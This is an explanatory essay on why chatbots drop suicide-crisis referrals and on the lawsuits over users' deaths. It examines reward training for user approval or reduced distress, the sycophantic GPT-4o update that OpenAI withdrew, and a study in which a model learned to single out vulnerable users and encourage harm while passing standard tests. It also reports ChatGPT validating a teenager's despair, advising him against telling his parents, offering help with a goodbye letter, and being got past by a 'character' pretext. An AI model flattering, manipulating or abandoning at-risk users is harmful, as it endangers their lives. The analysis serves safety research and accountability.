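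Another AI model coded what the replies contained, and one person checked 100 of them and agreed with 90.9% of the model's judgements. The persistence scores are probably more reliable, because two AI judges agreed 98.6% of the time on whether a reply contained a referral. They may still be too high, because a passing remark such as "988 is always there if you need it" counted as a referral even if the chatbot made no effort to persuade the user to call.

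## How rewards for approval or reduced distress can discourage referral

A chatbot that drops a referral after the user first declines it may have learned to do so in training. Developers train chatbots to give replies that score well. If the score depends on whether the user liked the reply or felt better after it, repeating a referral the user has just declined will probably score badly. Chai's reward for continued conversation had a similar weakness, but rewards for approval or reduced distress can discourage referral even if the company doesn't measure conversation length.

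### From raters' preferences to sycophancy

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when preference training makes a chatbot more sycophantic. Raters sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with a user's mistaken belief, because it seems kinder or because they share the mistake. The reward model then gives agreement a higher score, and training makes the chatbot more likely to agree.

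Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken belief 20% of the time before this training, and raters prefer the agreeing reply in 60% of comparisons. In the usual reward-model formula, a 60% preference corresponds to a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. If all the agreeing replies score alike and so do all the correcting ones, then

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × lead),

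where β is how hard the developer pushes the model towards high scores. The odds before training are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. With β = 1, the model ends up agreeing 27% of the time, and with β = 5, 65% of the time. A mild preference among raters can therefore become a strong habit in the chatbot.

Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, replies that agreed with the user scored higher on average than replies that corrected the error. Choosing the highest-scoring of several candidate replies increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others, so preference training can reduce sycophancy when the reward model scores corrections higher. None of the questions came from someone in distress, and raters may be even more reluctant to contradict a person in pain.

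Users themselves also seem to like sycophancy. In a live-chat experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot rated its replies about 0.4 points higher and their likelihood of returning about 0.5 points higher. They also became more certain that they were in the right and about 0.5 points less willing to repair the relationship. That last effect would matter for someone like Adam Raine, who was hurt by his mother's silence and needed her help.

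Average ratings can hide harm to a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users to train an open model that had already been safety-trained. Some of these users wanted a therapy chatbot to approve of violence or drug use. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such approval, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little change. The researchers had included gullibility in the vulnerable users' descriptions, which probably made them easier to spot than real people would be. But the experiment shows that a company could see good average ratings and safety scores while its chatbot failed the people most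 at risk.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI said the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

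In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave the details. The company trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added another signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

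Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be greater when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, as with thumbs ratings, because that person usually shares the belief expressed in the message. For example, a user who thinks his family would be better off without him is a poor judge of a reply that agrees.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, but none of those it required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gave it to a small share of them and compared their responses with everyone else's. OpenAI gave the users' responses more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

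An A/B test of this kind could hardly have detected a problem with suicidal users. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be about 150 people in a test with 100,000 users. Even if all of them had received a dangerous reply, the average rating would not have changed much.

Adam Raine died on 11 April, thirteen days before the rollout began, so the update can't explain anything ChatGPT wrote to him. Edelson PC quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed towards responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous" as evidence about the product Adam used, but OpenAI was describing what went wrong "in this update". The update is also unlikely to explain Zane Shamblin's final exchange in July, long after OpenAI had withdrawn it.

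Training for approval may still have shaped the version Adam used. OpenAI wrote in its first explanation that it generally uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train its models, and in its second that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". It has not published how much weight it gave user approval in training earlier versions. The version it restored, which it called more balanced, may have produced the message telling Adam that the timing of his death made complete sense.

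### When the score is the user's distress

A developer who distrusts thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might instead reward a chatbot for making people feel better. No public record shows that any company in these cases used a reward for reducing distress, but researchers have published several such rewards since mid-2025.

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at Tencent trained a small open model to comfort simulated users. Another language model played the user and updated an emotion score from 0 to 100 after every reply. The reward was the final score divided by 100, and conversations lasted at most ten turns. The chatbot's instructions were to improve its friend's mood or make their relationship closer. The training worked well by its own measure, raising the model's benchmark score from 13.3 to 79.2. Versions that didn't reason before replying tended to settle on generic lines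 such as "I'm here for you".

*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scores each reply by how far a simulated user's negative emotion falls and how far their willingness to trust or engage with the chatbot rises, weighting the two equally. A referral that makes the user 10 points more upset and 10 points less willing to engage scores −0.10, while a soothing reply with the opposite effects scores +0.10. The benchmark does include scenes in which the chatbot has to hold a boundary and the user isn't expected to be fully satisfied at the end. Current models did poorly in these scenes, which are the closest in the benchmark to repeating a referral to someone who has refused it.

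Other researchers have used similar signals. *MICA* (2026) rewards each reply that reduces a simulated user's unmet need for empathy. For chatbots that help with tasks, *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) assigns +1, 0 or −1 according to the emotion in the user's next message. All these rewards measure the user's state during the conversation, so they don't capture any help the user later gets through a referral.

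Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot is rewarded for reducing a user's expressed distress, and a user discloses suicidal thoughts. A soothing reply lowers his expressed distress by 2 points. Urging him to contact someone raises it by 1, because he feels brushed off or frightened, but has a 10% chance of leading him to human help. The chat log never shows whether he got that help, so the reward is +2 for soothing and −1 for the referral, and training favours soothing.

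If the developer could observe the help and gave it a value V, the referral would earn −1 + 0.1 × V on average. It would beat soothing only if V were above 30, the value of fifteen soothing replies. Most people would probably value getting help for a suicidal person much more than that, so the main obstacle is that the log doesn't record the help.

Two common choices make the referral's position worse. A developer may subtract points when a user becomes frustrated, which is sensible for a chatbot that books flights. Let f be that penalty, and let q be the share of successful referrals that the developer finds out about. The referral then wins only if

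V > (3 + f) / (0.1 × q).

| How the developer scores the conversation | Value of help needed for the referral to win |
|---|---|
| Records every success, no frustration penalty | Above 30 |
| Records every success, frustration penalty of 2 | Above 50 |
| Records one success in five, no frustration penalty | Above 150 |
| Ends the score at the last message | No value is high enough |

In the last row q is zero, so even a developer who valued human help enormously would train the chatbot to soothe. Ending the score when the conversation ends also penalises referrals that work quickly. A user who puts down the phone to wake his brother leaves with his distress still up by one point, while a user who stays can receive more soothing replies. If those replies lowered his distress by another 3 points, the chatbot would earn +5 in total, and V would have to exceed 60 for referral to score higher,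 even if every success were recorded.

A crisis scenario in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) shows how penalising a chatbot for frustrating the user can look reasonable. The user asked not to get "a hotline slogan" but also didn't want to be alone with their thoughts. Two chatbots lost points on restraint, one for giving lists of advice in every turn and the other for suggesting things to do before acknowledging the feeling. Those criticisms are fair, and the test scored safety separately. But a developer who averaged the restraint and safety scores into one reward could end up penalising any referral of a reluctant user.

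Soothing someone can help, since a calmer person may be safer that night and more willing to talk to someone. A good reply can also both soothe and refer. If the chatbot acknowledged the feeling first and asked what made calling hard, the referral might lower distress by 1 point and have a 40% chance of success. It would then be better than soothing alone whenever V was above 2.5. But if the log still ended at the last message, even this much better referral would score only 1 point, compared with 2 for soothing alone.

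### Possible repairs

Developers could have clinicians rate the replies. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) contains 718 test conversations written by clinicians and crisis counsellors, each with its own criteria for a good reply. Three clinicians who applied these criteria to final replies agreed moderately (0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). When clinicians labelled safety turn by turn, agreement was only about 0.03. Clinical ratings therefore look usable for final replies, but a reward built on those turn-by-turn labels would be mostly noise.

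Clinicians are also expensive, so developers often use AI models as raters. Rein and colleagues tested models' preferences by showing them one of their own replies that had missed a criterion, such as including a crisis resource, beside a reply that met it. For 85% of the missed criteria, weighted by importance, the model could recognise the criterion when told about it but didn't prefer the reply that met it when left to choose. Training on such preferences could teach a chatbot to keep leaving out the referral. Part of the result reflects style, because models chose the reply that met the criterion more often when another model had written it (34.0% of the time, up from 10.4%). Written criteria help AI raters but can bias them towards longer replies, which tended to meet more of the criteria.

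Another fix is to stop subtracting points for distress once a user has disclosed suicidal thoughts. In the worked example, this raises the referral's score from −1 to 0, but soothing still scores +2, so the developer would also have to stop rewarding soothing and give the referral a positive score. Even then, the rule works only if the system detects the disclosure, and it removes an incentive for gentle responses when the user most needs them.

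*Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) goes further by penalising every reply except crisis intervention when a user is at high risk. After training, the system ranked crisis intervention first in 90.8% of high-risk samples. The method's mathematical guarantee holds only as the penalty grows without limit. A very large penalty could also produce a chatbot that repeats a crisis number and does little else, much as Gemini 3.7 Flash did when simulated users refused help.

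Scoring the whole conversation would give the chatbot time to build trust before it urges the person to get help. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes a scoring system that subtracts points when an interviewer chatbot misses a warning sign or underestimates how serious a case is. In its example, a chatbot asks about sensitive subjects too early, the simulated patient denies any problem, and the chatbot misses the crisis. A chatbot that first builds rapport learns of the danger. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues against fixed scoring priorities, because a person may need reassurance first and practical guidance later. However, a chatbot trained with simulated patients may learn what persuades a language model to open up, and nobody knows how well that carries over to a frightened teenager.

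*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's safe-completion training, which multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A reply with a safety score of 0 gets no reward, however much the user likes it. An offer to help with a goodbye letter would therefore get no reward, provided the grader recognised it as unsafe. The method does less to encourage referrals. A soothing reply that contains nothing harmful might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and so get a higher reward than a referral that scores 0.6 and 1. To prevent this, the developer would have to count a missing referral as unsafe.

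Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough points for agreeing with a user's false belief to stop training from increasing sycophancy. They acknowledge that soft endorsement is hard to tell from neutral wording, and a chatbot under training may learn to exploit the mistakes of whatever system detects agreement. With a suicidal user, that system would have to allow "I can see why you're exhausted" but catch "I can see why you'd want to stop".

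Finally, a company could measure what happens outside the chat, for example by asking users who agreed in advance whether they contacted anyone. This is the only fix discussed here that would supply that information, which is missing from chat logs. Suppose one version of a chatbot gets 10% of users to human help and another gets 12%. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 3,800 answers for each version to detect the difference reliably. If one user in five answered, it would need about 19,000 users per version. ChatGPT has more than enough users, but those who answer may be doing better than those who don't, and people who died can't answer. Asking also means keeping sensitive records. Follow-up seems more useful for comparing finished versions than as a direct training reward, since a chatbot rewarded when users report contacting someone could learn to pressure them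 into saying they had.

### Did OpenAI want users to stay?

Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to make sessions as long as possible. The firm cites as evidence the memory feature, ChatGPT's frequent offers to keep talking, and the growth in Adam's use, which it says eventually exceeded 650 messages a day, counting both sides. In one message, ChatGPT told him it would be there with the "same voice, same stillness, always ready".

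Each of these facts has another plausible explanation. Memory saves people from repeating themselves. Offers to continue are common across the industry. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, 14 of the 17 chatbots made one in at least 82.5% of their replies to refusals. A gatekeeper would also offer to stay, although the chatbots that dropped referrals sooner tended to present themselves as the user's support. Adam's growing use shows that the product held his attention, but not that anyone at OpenAI had chosen session length as a goal.

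OpenAI denied having that goal three weeks before the Raines sued. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company wrote that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product was often a sign that it had worked. It introduced its break reminders the same day. But the company also said that it tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, and that it hopes satisfied users will subscribe "for the long haul".

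The denial is less reassuring than it sounds, because a company could ignore time spent and still end up favouring sycophancy. Adam was a paying subscriber, according to Edelson PC. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee brings in the same revenue whether he sends ten messages or 300, and extra messages add to the company's computing costs. OpenAI therefore had a stronger financial reason to bring him back each month than to prolong any one chat. Return visits can show that a product is useful or that someone has come to depend on it, and people in the live-chat experiment said they were more likely to return to a sycophantic chatbot.

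The most direct evidence on motive comes from inside OpenAI. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a November 2025 New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, compared the company's changes to ChatGPT to turning a dial that inadvertently destabilised some users. The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had worried that the April update was too eager to keep conversations going, but OpenAI overruled them after A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* adds that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success. These accounts rest on the same investigation, but OpenAI's own explanation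 of the update confirms that positive signals from users outweighed testers' doubts.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Times reporters that the company pays attention to return visits because they show ChatGPT is useful. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reprints her statement and reports that the company calls its aim "healthy engagement". OpenAI had some means of checking whether engagement was healthy. According to Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*, it and the MIT Media Lab published research in March 2025 that included more than 4 million conversations from 4,076 consenting users. The researchers also surveyed those users about how ChatGPT made them feel. Yet OpenAI acknowledged that May that its research on emotional reliance had not become part of how it decided whether to release a model.

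Taken together, this is good evidence that OpenAI valued return visits and let user approval decide at least one release. It is much weaker evidence that the company set out to make distressed users dependent, as Edelson PC alleges. In October 2025, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that ChatGPT should act like a friend if a user wants that, "not because we are usage-maxxing". But a suicidal user who turns down a crisis line and asks to keep talking is also saying what he wants, so a chatbot trained to please him could drop the referral even if nobody at the company cared how long he stayed.

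## What the records can and cannot prove about cause and responsibility

Public debate about these cases often conflates three claims: that the chatbot replied badly, that its reply contributed to the death, and that the company is legally liable. A family could prove the first but not the second, or prove both and still lose in court. Even proof that OpenAI wanted users to keep coming back would not show that anything ChatGPT wrote contributed to a death.

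### What each claim needs

To show that a chatbot replied badly, a family needs the transcript and a standard to judge it by. The Raines already have a good case that ChatGPT did. More context might make some of the printed replies look less bad, such as the one about Adam's brother, but it is hard to imagine any context that would excuse an offer to help a suicidal 16-year-old write a goodbye letter.

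To show that a reply contributed to the death, the family has to compare what happened with what would have happened after a better reply. No transcript records that alternative, so the evidence is always indirect. The most useful evidence is a reply that changed something specific. When Adam wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so that someone would try to stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to. The full logs may show whether he dropped the idea because of that reply, and his parents can testify whether they found anything. If he did drop it, they lost a warning, though nobody can be sure what would have followed. The effect of a reply that only agreed with his despair is much harder to trace, because he might have felt the same without it.

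Timing and repetition are weaker evidence. J. Eli Wade-Scott, a lawyer for the Raines, told PolitiFact that ChatGPT was "the last thing that Adam talked to". That gave the chatbot a last chance to get him help, but it doesn't show how much the chatbot influenced him. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, Charbel Habib said the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son Mathias's sessions with ChatGPT. He believes the chatbot convinced Mathias that someone with his character was bound to suffer. The count shows that the conversations kept returning to the theme, but not whether Mathias or ChatGPT introduced it, or what Mathias took from it.

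Statistics could help if anyone knew how much bad replies raise the risk. Let R be the risk of death among people who received bad replies, divided by the risk among similar people who received good ones. Of those who died after bad replies, the share who would otherwise have lived is at least

(R − 1) / R.

If using a chatbot made suicide 1.5 times as likely, a third of suicides among its users would be attributable to it, and if it doubled the risk, half would be. Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so a family relying on statistics alone would need to show that the chatbot more than doubled the risk. No study has estimated this effect for any of these chatbots. Families therefore depend on evidence about the individual, such as the exchange about what Adam wanted to leave in his room.

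Liability depends on legal questions as well as factual ones. In California, a jury decides whether the defendant's conduct or product was a "substantial factor" in the harm. It doesn't have to be the only cause, so OpenAI could be liable even if Adam had been at risk for years. For their product claims, the Raines must also show that the law treats ChatGPT as a product and that its design was defective or its warnings inadequate. Evidence that OpenAI could foresee the danger will help them. PolitiFact quotes an OpenAI report, based on data from before Adam's death, which said users might form social relationships with the AI, "reducing their need for human interaction". The report is good evidence that the company had thought about dependence, but it doesn't show how dependence affected Adam.

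### OpenAI's answer to the Raines

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. Its main claim, quoted in a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal, is that a full reading of the chats shows Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, 1001rss' repost of an NBC News report, gives the company's fallback argument that, if anything can be called a cause, Adam's misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm "in whole or in part". "In part" matters because California juries can divide fault between the parties and reduce the damages to match.

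OpenAI first argues that Adam was at risk long before he used ChatGPT. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that Adam told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts had begun at 11 and that a medication had worsened his depression. If this is accurate, ChatGPT did not start his suicidal thoughts, but it could still have made them more dangerous. The family's lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else". The family's complaint also includes the message in which Adam said he had been suicidal since he was about 11, so the two sides seem to disagree less about his history than about what OpenAI was obliged to do after he told ChatGPT about it.

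OpenAI also points to the people around Adam. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) quotes the filing, which says Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to others "with cries for help, which he said were ignored". Edelson answers that ChatGPT advised Adam against telling his parents. The logs can prove what Adam wrote, but not what the people around him saw or understood.

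This argument also creates a problem for OpenAI, because if Adam told ChatGPT that his appeals were failing, his messages were evidence that telling him to reach out again wouldn't be enough. ChatGPT could have asked whom he had told and what he had said, and helped him find someone else.

OpenAI says that Adam got around its safeguards. The family's complaint partly supports this. It says ChatGPT gave him the suicide hotline number several times, and that he easily got past these warnings by offering harmless reasons, such as "building a character". The family treats this as a design failure and blames an instruction in the Model Spec to "assume best intentions". OpenAI's argument is weaker for several of the printed exchanges, in which Adam was plainly talking about himself rather than claiming to write fiction, and ChatGPT still replied badly.

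OpenAI's weakest factual defense is its terms of use. They require under-18s to have a parent's consent, forbid using ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm", and forbid bypassing its safeguards. Users also agree that they use it "at your sole risk". Edelson called it amazing to argue that Adam broke the terms "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". Edelson's argument is stronger than OpenAI's. OpenAI had written instructions for how its models should talk to suicidal users, so it expected such conversations, and manufacturers generally have to design for misuse they can foresee. California also lets minors back out of most contracts they sign.

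OpenAI said GPT-4o passed thorough mental health testing before release, but Edelson said the company rushed it to market without full testing. Both could be describing the same tests, since GPT-4o scored perfectly on OpenAI's older self-harm test but did much worse on a later, harder one.

OpenAI also argues that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars the family's claims. This federal law generally stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, such as a forum member's harmful post. But ChatGPT wrote its replies to Adam itself, and the Raines are suing over its design and its lack of warnings. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* explains that courts in social media cases have blocked claims about other people's posts but allowed claims about a platform's own design. National Law Review's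 *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) calls it highly unlikely that Section 230 will protect AI companies. That is probably right, although how the law applies to chatbots remains unsettled.

### A hundred referrals and 377 flags

OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals and the family's count of 377 flagged messages can both be correct. If there were exactly 100 referrals, each answering a different flagged message, ChatGPT would have answered the other 277 (73%) without one. This would fit Fortune's (2025) summary of the complaint, which says the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. The real overlap is unknown, because some referrals may have answered messages that no classifier flagged, and several may have come in a single exchange.

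OpenAI's count also combines referrals to "crisis resources and trusted individuals". ChatGPT's offer to help Adam "think through who might be safest" to talk to could therefore be included, even though ChatGPT offered in the next sentence to keep things "just us".

Even if ChatGPT had given a referral in reply to each of the 377 flagged messages, that would not show that it responded adequately, because a count of referrals leaves out the rest of each reply and what followed. Both sides have the logs, so they could agree on a random sample of Adam's disclosures and have clinicians grade the replies without knowing which side had hired them.

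The referrals have another weakness as a legal defence. OpenAI says Adam's "failure to heed warnings" was among the causes of the harm. A crisis line number tells a user where to find help, but it doesn't warn him or his parents that the chatbot's safeguards may weaken in a long conversation. The Raines are suing partly over the lack of such a warning about the product.

### The conversations nobody sees

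A case like Adam's becomes public only if relatives get into the dead person's phone or computer, find the chats, and contact a lawyer or a reporter. Juliana Peralta's parents didn't learn about her conversations until 2025, more than a year after her death. Other families may never look, so the known cases probably undercount the deaths that followed bad replies.

The records can't show whether bad replies raise the risk of suicide. Imagine a million suicidal users, of whom 100,000 receive bad replies and 900,000 receive good ones. If 2 in every 1,000 die by suicide whatever the chatbot writes, 200 deaths follow bad replies. If bad replies double the risk, 400 deaths follow them. In both situations, lawyers could find dozens of appalling transcripts. To tell the two situations apart, a researcher would also need to count the 1,800 deaths among users who received good replies, but those deaths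 rarely lead to lawsuits.

People whom a chatbot helped are even harder to find. Someone who called a crisis line because ChatGPT suggested it has no reason to sue and may never mention it. If good replies had prevented 200 deaths, the survivors would look like any other users in the records. OpenAI can't fill this gap by assuming that more lives were saved than lost.

In February 2026, OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment on the lawsuits because first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. That is reasonable for judging why someone died, but less so for judging whether ChatGPT wrote something dangerous, since OpenAI has the conversations.

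### Altman's 1,500 deaths a week

In an interview with Tucker Carlson in September 2025, Sam Altman estimated that about 1,500 ChatGPT users die by suicide each week. He took a worldwide figure of about 15,000 suicides a week and assumed that a tenth of the world's population talks to ChatGPT. He added that these users had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and that it probably hadn't saved their lives.

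This calculation didn't use records of any user's death. It assumes that ChatGPT's users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, although they may differ in age, country and health. It also assumes that ChatGPT has no effect on that rate, so the estimate can't show how many people ChatGPT failed or helped. Altman was guessing when he said that the users who died had probably discussed suicide with it.

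The estimate is a useful reminder of scale. So many people use ChatGPT that many of them would die by suicide even if it were harmless. Someone's use of it before dying is therefore almost no evidence against it. The messages ChatGPT wrote to that person are much better evidence. Even a small effect could matter enormously at this scale, as these invented effects show.

| Change in users' risk | Deaths a week | Additional deaths | Chance that a given death was one of the additional ones |
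|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500 | 0 | 0% |
| 10% higher | 1,650 | 150 | 9% |
| 50% higher | 2,250 | 750 | 33% |
| Doubled | 3,000 | 1,500 | 50% |

In the second row, ChatGPT would contribute to 150 additional deaths a week, but no family could use the statistics to show that their relative's death was probably one of them. If ChatGPT instead reduced deaths by 10%, it would save 150 people a week, and they would not know that it had saved them.

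OpenAI could try to measure such an effect. Altman's figures imply roughly 10 suicides a year for every 100,000 people. At that rate, by the usual statistical standards, a study would need to follow about 15 million users in each of two groups for a year to detect a 10% reduction. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. Giving half of them a version that researchers believed was more dangerous would be indefensible, but OpenAI could release a safer version gradually and compare those who received it first with those still waiting. Matching accounts to death records would be harder, because it would require users' consent and help from many governments.

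### Trials of benefit and harm

Researchers have so far measured symptoms and attitudes, which change in far more people and far sooner. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz and colleagues, 2025) studied 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned them either to use Therabot, a chatbot designed for treatment, for four weeks or to join a waiting list. Symptoms of all three conditions improved more in the Therabot group.

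The Therabot trial is good evidence that a chatbot that writes its own replies can help people with mental health problems. But it has the same weakness as Tessa's trial, since it compared the chatbot only with a waiting list. Staff also monitored Therabot's conversations and could contact participants when something went wrong. The trial therefore supports the use of a purpose-built, monitored chatbot, which is very different from what Adam was using.

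The evidence of harm from everyday use is less clear. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or one of two voices and to different kinds of conversation. Those who chose to use ChatGPT more each day ended the study lonelier, more dependent on it and less social. But the researchers did not assign how much people used it, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use.

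The 2025 live-chat experiment on sycophancy avoids this problem because the researchers randomly assigned which chatbot people used, but they measured people's attitudes immediately after a single conversation. The 2026 audits by Liao and colleagues and by Nepal and colleagues are closest in subject to the lawsuits, but both used a program or a script in place of a human user, so they could not measure harm or benefit to a real person. A jury could not get a value for R from any of these studies.

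### The courts up to December 2026

Judges have decided whether some of these suits may continue, but not whether any chatbot contributed to a death. In May 2025, the judge in Megan Garcia's case let most of her claims against Character.AI proceed. At that stage, a court assumes the allegations are true and asks whether the law would offer a remedy. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) says the judge rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protects chatbot output. National Law Review describes a narrower decision, in which Character.AI could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but the court was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

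Lawyers also disagree about whether the ruling treated the chatbot as a product. National Law Review says it did, because Garcia's claims concerned specific design features of Character.AI, while Mondaq says the question stayed open. The two readings are fairly close, since the judge let the product claims proceed but never finally decided them. The companies settled in January 2026 without admitting liability. Companies may settle to avoid trial costs or bad publicity, or because they fear losing, so the settlement is poor evidence about fault.

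A federal court's ruling in Florida doesn't bind the state judges hearing the ChatGPT cases in California. In its filings there, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". National Law Review expects that description to decide the whole dispute if a court accepts it, because product liability law doesn't cover services. That seems too strong, since the Raines are also suing for negligence, which doesn't require a product.

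The Raines' case has slowed since San Francisco Superior Court combined the twelve cases as proceeding JCCP 5431. OpenAI supported combining them, but the Raines and one other plaintiff objected. The order of February 2026 paused every case until a trial judge took over, and barred discovery motions and further challenges to the complaints in the meantime. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers, a liaison and a six-member committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). He told the lawyers to work together without undue delay. KQED reported on 1 December 2026 that the families were still pressing their claims in San Francisco. The court appears not to have set a trial date or ruled on whether OpenAI is liable.

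Combining the cases lets one judge settle shared questions, such as whether Section 230 applies. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect OpenAI to raise the same defences in all eight of the cases they first asked to combine. Causation will still need separate evidence for each person. Federal judge Richard Seeborg made a similar point on 13 April 2026 in a suit for the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then died by suicide. OpenAI asked him to dismiss the suit because Adams's estate was already suing in state court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Seeborg refused, partly because whether ChatGPT's design caused her death was "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused her son's. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) reports that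 Altman and some investors must also defend the suit. Seeborg ruled on which courts could hear the claims and did not decide whether they were true.

Some of the best evidence about influence may come from plaintiffs who are alive. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that only five of the first eight cases concerned deaths. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over Mathias Habib's death and the others over harm to people's mental health. Unlike Adam Raine or Zane Shamblin, living plaintiffs can describe what they believed before and after a conversation, and OpenAI's lawyers can question them about it, though their memories may be unreliable and they have money at stake.

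Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to a summary by Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), each state filed in its own courts and alleged that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while its design exposed children and other vulnerable users to serious risks. Bernard and Hendrix found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the states share lawyers and that the complaints contain long identical passages. The suits therefore shouldn't count as eight independent investigations.

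The states may have an easier task than the families. To win a claim of deceptive marketing, a state generally has to show that a company misled consumers, not that its product contributed to a particular death. A state could therefore win without settling what caused Adam's death. According to Știrile ProTV's *Marile companii de IA, date în judecată*, the states are asking for financial penalties and for a ban on developing AI models that can improve themselves unless OpenAI can guarantee that the models respect human values. Florida, which sued in June, asked its court in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The court had not ruled when Știrile ProTV reported on the request in November.
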